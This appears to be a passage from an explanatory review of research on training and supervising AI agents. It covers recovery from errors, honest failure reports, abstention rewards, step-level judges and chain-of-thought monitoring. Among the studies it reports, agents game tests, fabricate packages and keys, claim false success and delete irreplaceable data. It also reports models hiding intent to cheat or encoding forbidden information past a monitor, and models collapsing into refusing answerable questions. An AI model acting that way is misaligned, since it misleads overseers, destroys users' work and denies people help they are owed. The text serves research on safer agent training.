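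In these tests, the researchers restored the earlier state exactly. A developer can do this during training by saving copies of the environment, but a deployed agent usually has to undo its own actions. Bang and colleagues found that agents rarely do so unprompted. They pushed agents off course during tasks the agents had previously completed, then checked whether the agents returned to the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B returned less than 1% of the time on average. Instructing the agents to restore that state raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 points across the models and both operating systems.

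This test is stricter than most measures of recovery. The screen must match the earlier state, and replaying the original remaining actions must complete the task. An agent that finds a different way to complete the task fails the test, so these rates aren't comparable with the 52% that Duan and colleagues reported.

The instructions helped general-purpose models more than models with extra training for computer use. Bang and colleagues suggest that training only on forward progress may weaken a model's ability to go back. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish this, but it is consistent with the reason for training on failed states.

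Trying to return to an earlier state can also do harm. When Bang and colleagues added a restoration procedure to full tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 38.8% to 41.6%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure averages only two runs, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Still, the failures show how harm can arise. In one, the agent acted as if a font menu was open again, although a terminal window covered the screen. An agent that tries to undo a mistake therefore needs to check the result before it continues.

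## Steps that cannot be repaired: stopping, reporting and working around

Some failed steps have no legitimate repair. Suppose the shop manager asks how many orders above 100 euros came in during March of last year, and those orders are in an archive the agent has no permission to open. The agent might find a monthly export it is allowed to read and count the orders there, which would be a repair. It might report that it lacks access and give no number. It might make up a number and present it as the count. Or it might find the administrator's password in a settings file, log in and count the orders in the archive, which would be a forbidden detour.

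The rewards in the first two columns come from a grader that compares the agent's number with the true count. The grading rule is different in the other two columns.

| Response | Export exists, number graded | No export, number graded | No export, only a report earns 1 | Number graded, any report earns 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 1 | Impossible | Impossible | 1 if possible |
| Honest report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
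| False claim of success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden detour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Likely fault | Never reporting | Only detours pay | Giving up on tasks that look impossible | Giving up on hard tasks |

If every training task has a solution, an honest report of failure always earns zero, so any response with some chance of passing earns more on average. A made-up number earns at least as much as the report, and more on average if the grader sometimes accepts wrong numbers. Using the export and using the password earn the same reward because they produce the same number.

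Many step scores share this weakness. Monte Carlo estimation, AgentPRM and GiGPO all derive their scores from the final grade, so they would score the password login above the report. Training from failed states could even make the detour more likely. If eight attempts start at the locked archive and only the one that uses the password passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. To discourage the detour, a developer needs feedback that reflects permissions, such as the output of a program that checks which account ran each query.

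Adding unsolvable tasks helps only if the reward changes too. When the developer knows that a task has no legitimate solution, the whole reward can go to the report, as in the third column. The agent doesn't know which tasks these are, however. Suppose it sees a chance *u* that the task is unsolvable, and would succeed with probability *p* if it were solvable. A report then earns *u* on average and an attempt earns (1 − *u*)*p*, so reporting pays better when

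$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

At *u* = 10%, the agent should give up only if its chance of solving a solvable task is below 11%. At 30% the threshold is 43%, and at 50% it should always give up.

### Mathematics problems without an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained models with a reward of this kind. They used a language model to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

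Reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, the trained model refused 85% of the set. Its refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions also rose, from 9% to 99%, although the training data contained only mathematics.

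Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on problems that do have answers. On GSM8K, the same model's accuracy was 85% with the mixed data and 90% without it. When half the training problems were unanswerable, the related Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45% on answerable tests, compared with 55% when it trained only on answerable problems. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart should have refused everything at that share, so Qwen2.5-7B had evidently learned to distinguish many of them.

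The right share also depends on the model. After training with a 10% share, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. It needed a 30% share to learn to refuse them.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty data. In a manual check, only about 87% of the altered problems met the criteria, so training may sometimes have rewarded the models for giving up on problems they could have solved. The models also trained on fewer answerable problems, which may have lowered accuracy too. The accuracy figures don't separate these causes or show how much of the drop came from refusals.

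### Contradictory tests and missing packages

A coding agent can change how it will be graded. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. Some changes replaced a single expected value, and others added a second check that required a different result for the same input. Agents were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if the tests were flawed, so any agent that passed had violated its instructions.

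On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory checks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that tracked how many times a test had called it and returned a different answer the second time, or created an object that compared as equal to any text.

Letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed helped them repair their code, but it also helped them cheat. Their average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

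Giving agents a way to stop had a much larger effect. Zhong and colleagues told them that if they found an error in the task, they should submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the attempt. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss in performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. These experiments compare finished models, so they can't show whether a particular training reward caused the cheating.

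*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, found similar behaviour in agents that install software and prepare it for testing. The test projects needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. SetupX, an existing setup system, wrote a fake replacement in all 16 runs that had no rule against this, and in 15 of the 24 runs where the prompt explicitly forbade it.

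Neither of two models did this in any of 16 runs with a simpler agent that Matter built with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report. The samples are small, and the simpler agent differs from SetupX in other ways. When Matter added the same measures to Repo2Run, another setup system, they worked only after a new prompt put less emphasis on passing tests.

Matter also removed components from three real projects, and SetupX correctly restored each one from a public source. In a fourth project, a new test required a secret key that SetupX could not obtain. It tried to guess the key, then invented one, wrote a package that returned it and changed the test to expect the matching signature. In all four projects, the agent supplied a missing part and got the tests to pass, although the fourth case is a detour rather than a repair.

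### How much a pass can hide

Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

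| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. METR considers none of them robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which could understate the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks legitimately. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

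In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns that contributed, including reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks.

### Carrying on without the tool

An agent can also respond badly to a blocked step without breaking any rule on access. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made solvable tasks infeasible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. Before starting each task, models had to judge whether it was feasible, and could answer with a stop signal. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Solving more of the original tasks did not imply better judgement, since Qwen3.5-9B had solved 57.9% of them and GPT-5.5 had solved 51.1%.

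*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that when a tool fails partway through a task, agents state a value they don't have, or invent a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool's reply marks the call as failed, which fits the earlier finding that agents catch explicit errors more often than silent ones. Adding one sentence to the prompt that names a failure state cut the rate about tenfold. Developers can therefore prevent some false reports by changing the tool or the prompt, without retraining the agent.

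Agents also make false claims at the end of whole tasks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' final messages with what they had done in tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. In the areas where only the agent could act, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the tasks they failed. In a telecom setting where the customer could act too, they did so in 3%.

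A developer who wants to reward honest reports must be able to recognise false ones, and language-model judges were poor at this. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench. Judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success, so using one to assign rewards could teach an agent to sound more certain.

### Paying for reports without paying for surrender

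The simplest way to encourage reports is to give them a fixed reward, as in the last column of the reward table. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the size of this reward as a setting that controls how often a model abstains. With a reward of 0.3, an agent scores higher on average by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 30%, even if practice would have raised that chance. A successful workaround also still gets a higher reward than a report.

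Another option is to penalise errors. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0. An answer that is right with probability *p* then earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and with λ = 4.5, it should answer only when it is at least 82% sure.

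Training may not produce this behaviour. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They tested it on 500 questions that it got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates. When the reward from the hard questions no longer affected training, the model kept answering the easy ones.

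The losses on hard questions had strengthened a general tendency to refuse. If the model answers with probability *q*, the effect of training on that choice shrinks with *q*(1 − *q*), as it does for rare repairs, so once a model almost never answers, training can hardly reverse this. Che and colleagues prove that the effect of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks by the same factor, so the penalty can't restore answering either. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 updates.

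GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers wrongly. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 4.5. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, although the 4.5-point penalty was meant to require 82%.

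Che and colleagues instead have the model answer every question and report its confidence. They reward correct answers and accurate confidence during training, and the developer decides afterwards how much confidence to require. An agent could practise this way in a simulated environment, but it would have to report its confidence before any step it couldn't undo. An agent may also be certain that a step will succeed, such as logging in with the administrator's password, without having permission to take it.

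*TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. The reward is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. But an agent may fail every attempt either because the task is impossible or because it hasn't yet learned to do the task, and in the second case the reward would teach it to stop trying. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also gives a larger reward for refusing difficult questions, but reduces it when the model refuses too often during training.

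OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward the model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. They need solvable tasks alongside the broken ones, or an agent could earn the reward by always stopping. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a test of 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to proceed. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

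Some agents stopped too late. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled before discovering that there was no suitable seat. They then reported the problem, but the traveller was left without a flight. A reward based only on the final message would have given this honest report full credit. Liu and colleagues therefore also check the record of tool calls and fail any agent that has already taken the critical action, whatever it reports afterwards.

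## What each kind of feedback tells an overseer

The agent that cancelled a flight too early reported the problem honestly, but only its tool calls showed that it had acted in the wrong order. An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking an agent's work, can read a record of the steps to find faults in a finished attempt or to stop one that is going wrong. The overseer can also reward individual steps during training.

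Training an agent on a judge model's scores can make the judge less useful for detecting cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in two ways, and the judge always detects the first and never the second. If the first kind makes up 90% of the cheating, the judge detects 90% of it. A developer then trains the agent on the judge's scores, which removes the first kind and leaves the second. The agent may cheat less than before, but the judge now detects none of the remaining cheating.

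### What a pass or a fail leaves out

In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the build, and the grader recorded a success. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation.

Rahman and colleagues audited agent runs for safety and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Language models made the final judgements, but they disagreed enough on these rare cases that the paper gives the prevalence only as a range.

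Step scores can miss such an action. The agent had little chance of finishing the build with a full disk. Deleting the directory raised that chance, so a Monte Carlo estimate or AgentPRM's progress score would probably have rated the deletion among the best steps in the run. To catch it, a judge would have to consider what the deletion destroyed.

A failing result can be just as uninformative. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so an overseer who read only the end of the record would usually find nothing wrong.

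Grades also don't show whether an agent caught its own mistake. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed what they had missed. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues call these contrasts directional because the samples are small. If they hold, a high pass rate on software with good tests is weak evidence of how an agent would do where nothing checks its work.

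### Labels that allow for exploration and repair

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge individual steps. It contains 1,000 attempts at 200 tasks, including web research, function calling and simulated customer service. Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps and agreed on 89.1% of them.

A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task. Finding an earlier error and taking suitable action to correct it also earns +1, whereas the labels of Lightman and colleagues did not extend to such repairs. A reasonable step with little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error, gets 0, so necessary trial and error does not count as failure. Wrong or harmful steps get −1, as does repeating a failed action without changing strategy.

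After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If the shop agent reads cents as euros, its query gets −1, and so does its tidy report of the resulting count. If it checks the units and corrects the query instead of reporting the count, that step gets +1. This rule prevents a judge from crediting careful work based on a false number, but it also means that one mistake can produce several negative labels.

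The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, matched 81.6% of the human labels. It was right about the first error in 65.8% of attempts, including those where neither the model nor the annotators found an error.

Based on the published label shares and step counts, a judge that called every step correct would match about 63% of the labels. On the function-calling tasks it would match about 77%, more than most of the 20 models did. The models also tended to call steps correct. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, perhaps because it often becomes clear only later whether a search was useful.

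An agent's share of correct steps can mislead an overseer too. The agent with the lowest success rate, a 4-billion-parameter model, had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making more errors.

### Finding the first mistake in a long run

Most of those attempts were short. Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark called Traverse from longer attempts, and people marked the first mistake in each failed one. The researchers asked six large models to find that mistake and to decide whether each attempt had failed.

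The score for the second task is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that had failed) and recall (the share of failed runs that the judge flagged). The table also gives the F1 of a judge that flags every run, calculated from the numbers of failed and correct runs in the benchmark.

| Domain | Average steps | Best judge, exact first mistake | Best judge, F1 for failed runs | F1 if every run is flagged |
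|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 28 | 26.8% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Terminal tasks | 33 | 32.3% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Biological data analysis | 10 | 63.2% | 80.0% | 54.3% |

(The average lengths are for the larger collection from which the benchmark comes.)

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. However, only the short data-analysis runs show the judges clearly beating a baseline that flags every run. On the two domains with long runs, even the best judges barely beat that baseline. The F1 on terminal tasks is high mostly because three quarters of those runs failed.

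The judges also erred in different directions. GPT-5.5 found 82% of the failed software runs, but about 40% of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures. An overseer who switched between them would see a very different failure rate for the same agent.

Locating a mistake only approximately can still save an overseer work. On software runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. A person could start with the seven steps around its guess instead of reading all 28, but would have to look elsewhere about half the time. In about 43% of the failed runs in the wider study, the trouble built up gradually and there was no single step to find, and the analysis of first mistakes leaves those runs out.

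Training helps a judge locate mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter judge, on 1,904 runs with step labels. On failed runs, the main part of its reward is the share of correct steps it leaves alone multiplied by the share of faulty steps it catches. A judge that called every step correct would therefore get zero for this part, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5. Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, and the skill carried over to the scientific tasks, which it had not trained on.

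### Learning to find faults from the verdict alone

Step labels are expensive and may not always be needed to train a judge. In the early mathematics experiments, Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on outcomes, and it apparently learned to check reasoning. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) turned this side effect into a training method called TIPS in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*.

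The judge reads an attempt, writes its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if wrong. The step labels don't affect the reward. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the judge wrote, so training reinforces whatever checking led to correct predictions.

Training with TIPS on 3,200 attempts raised a 4-billion-parameter thinking model's F1 from 60.3% to 85.2% on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. On AgentProcessBench, the same model's accuracy at identifying the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%, and two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points.

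An inequality in the paper accounts for the difference. Let *Z* be the judge's written reasoning, **Y** the true step labels, *D* the true outcome and *R* what the judge can tell before reasoning. With information measured in bits,

$$I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid \mathbf{Y},R)$$

The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the step labels. The right side contains the judge's initial uncertainty about the outcome, a term for the judge's remaining error rate *P*ₑ, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even given every step label.

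Suppose the judge starts with one bit of uncertainty about the outcome and ends up wrong 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47. In mathematics, the step labels nearly determine the outcome. If they leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps. Step labels can leave more uncertainty about an agent's outcome, because an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step, for example by never running a necessary search. If they leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

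Locating a mistake among 20 equally likely steps takes 4.3 bits, so even 0.43 bits is far too little. The theory therefore explains why some information about steps must appear, but not the large gain on ProcessBench. In practice, that gain depended on written reasoning. A version that output only labels improved by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the same model with reasoning.

The side effect can also disappear during training. One 7-billion-parameter model kept getting better at verdicts while its step judgements improved and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it found a shortcut to the verdict. A developer who tracked only verdict accuracy would not notice the decline in step judgements.

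### Choosing among finished attempts

Step scores can also help an overseer pick one of several attempts without training the agent further. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared an ORM and a PRM at this task. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and were trained on data labelled by GPT-4o. They chose among 30 attempts at each of 485 questions that require several tools, such as web search and Python.

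When an untrained model made the attempts, the PRM chose correctly 42.7% of the time and the ORM 23.9%. With a fine-tuned model, the PRM reached 60.3%, about 11 points above the ORM. That figure fell to 55.4% when the PRM's training steps included only the tool call and not the tool's reply, so what the environment returns is part of the evidence about a step.

The PRM's lead depended on how Nath and colleagues combined its step scores. The 60.3% comes from ranking each attempt by its highest step score. Ranking by the lowest score, the average or the product gave between 23% and 26%, far below the ORM. They compared these rules on the same questions they used for the main result, which may overstate how well the best rule works.

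Ranking attempts by their minimum or average step score was found to heavily penalise those in which the agent made an error and then fixed it. Using the maximum avoids this, and the maximum usually comes from a late step, when the agent may already have the answer. But the maximum doesn't reflect any faults. If the steps score 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95, the maximum is 0.95 whether the second step was a harmless failed query or the deletion of a database. An overseer could rank attempts by the score of a late step and separately inspect any attempt that contains a very low score.

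Combining a verdict with step labels may also help. *AgentProcessBench* tested judges that first kept the attempts they believed had succeeded, then chose the one with the best step labels. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, accuracy on a set of research questions rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. The published scores are all consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the gain is probably four questions.

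Scout provides larger-scale evidence. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate was 81.8% for a single attempt, 90.2% when Scout chose among multiple attempts, and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. Scout's improvement on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%, possibly because most of its training runs came from terminal tasks.

### The argument for supervising process

The research organisation Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that developers should prefer process supervision for safety reasons. It defined the term more strictly than most of the training studies do. Under its definition, people should be able to understand how a system divides up a task, and should judge each part by whether it is the right thing to do, without relying on how well it turned out.

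Ought compares process supervision with the way engineers came to trust the James Webb Space Telescope. They couldn't test it in earlier launches, so they relied on a well-understood plan and parts. A system for reviewing medical research could work similarly, with separate steps that find studies, check whether each was a randomised trial, assess its risk of bias and combine those that remain.

Some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, have no outcome that a developer can use for training. Even where outcomes are available, a capable system may learn to influence the measurement instead of achieving the goal. If tampering with a sensor is easier than doing the work, enough training on the sensor's readings will favour tampering.

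By this definition, step scores derived from the final grade, such as Monte Carlo estimates, are a form of outcome supervision. Having a person or model judge whether an action seems sound is closer to what Ought meant by process supervision.

Ought also describes the main obstacle to process-based systems. Training a whole system on its results almost always improves the measured result, but gradually changes the parts until nobody can interpret them separately. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end training because it improved results. Ought expected strong pressure in the same direction elsewhere, and thought process-based systems would survive only if they were competitive.

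### Rewarding foresight instead of hindsight

A later method turns part of this argument into a training rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a reward that arrives later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that later reward also reinforces the early action. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) cuts this connection. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

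$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

In the example where a bonus for repairs led an agent to delete a table in order to restore it, ordinary training reinforces the deletion because it leads to the later bonus. Under MONA, the bonus would reinforce only the restoration, and the deletion would be reinforced only if the overseer approved of the deletion itself.

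Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that all had the same right answer, so that trivial code would pass.
- In the second, a language model reviews loan applications. An applicant's nationality affects how the loan performs, and a monitor checks the model's notes for references to it. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in notes that the monitor accepted, and then to use it in the decision.
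- In the third, a simple agent pushes blocks around a grid while a camera records its score. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera so that it could score twice.

MONA prevented the hack in each setting. In the programming test, across ten training runs per method, the MONA agent earned less of the reward used in training but wrote better code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests. The ordinary agents also received step rewards, so scoring individual steps was not enough to prevent the hacks. Keeping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps also mattered. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on observed results, multi-step hacking could return.

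The first two settings have only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three to make the hack possible. These settings show that the mechanism works, but not how often such hacks arise in ordinary agent work.

MONA can make an agent less capable, because the agent can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Similarly, if the overseer thinks a repair such as restoring an old backup is pointless, a MONA agent gets no credit when that repair saves the task. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, both for this reason and because they consider the present risks limited.

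The method also doesn't address single actions that look better than they are. For example, the video-editing agent inflated its step scores by repeatedly inspecting footage. Each step score counted only for its own turn, much as in MONA, but the judge approved nearly every inspection. Removing the incentive to plan a hack doesn't help when each step of the hack earns approval on its own.

### When the reasoning becomes a target

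An agent's record contains its actions and, for many models, a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts. That reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat before the agent carries it out. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they strongly penalised such plans during training, the model learned to hide its intention to cheat and kept cheating.

In the example of the shop's locked archive, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for the correct number, and the developer subtracts 1.5 either for stating a plan to use the administrator's password or for logging in with it.

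| Response | Result only | Penalty for stating the plan | Penalty for logging in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that it lacks access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States the plan, then logs in | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logs in without stating the plan | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

If the developer penalises the statement, the agent gets the highest reward by logging in without mentioning it. Penalising the login instead gives the highest reward for reporting that it lacks access, whatever the agent writes beforehand. The result-only reward encourages the login but gives the agent no reason to conceal it. Training on results still changes the reasoning, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, but on average it makes the agent less likely to mention the login only if not mentioning it is correlated with better results.

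Scoring actions is therefore safer than scoring reasoning, but many step judges score both. Rahman and colleagues count a wrong thought as an error if the agent commits to it, and the annotators in *ToolComp* marked thoughts, actions and inputs separately. Scoring thoughts does no harm when an overseer is looking for faults. But if a developer uses such a judge as a reward, as Rahman and colleagues propose for accurate verifiers, the agent may learn to write thoughts that score well.

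A developer could instead show the reward judge only the actions and tool results, and reserve the agent's reasoning for a separate monitor that has no influence on training. The judge would then lose some context. For example, it could see whether the agent checked a directory's contents before deleting it, but not why the agent deleted it.

OpenAI has said its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during training, but its reasoning monitors still became less effective with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" from previous models. According to the system card passage in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, this means Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

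OpenAI tested Astra under normal conditions and when it had an incentive to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests that instructed the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

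None of this shows that training rewards caused the decline. If the graders never saw the reasoning, they could not have rewarded it directly, but rewards for results or actions might still have changed how much the model writes down. Unlike earlier models, Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed were less concerned about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

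A record of actions is less prone to this problem. The archive's access log would show the administrator's login even if the agent had never mentioned the password.
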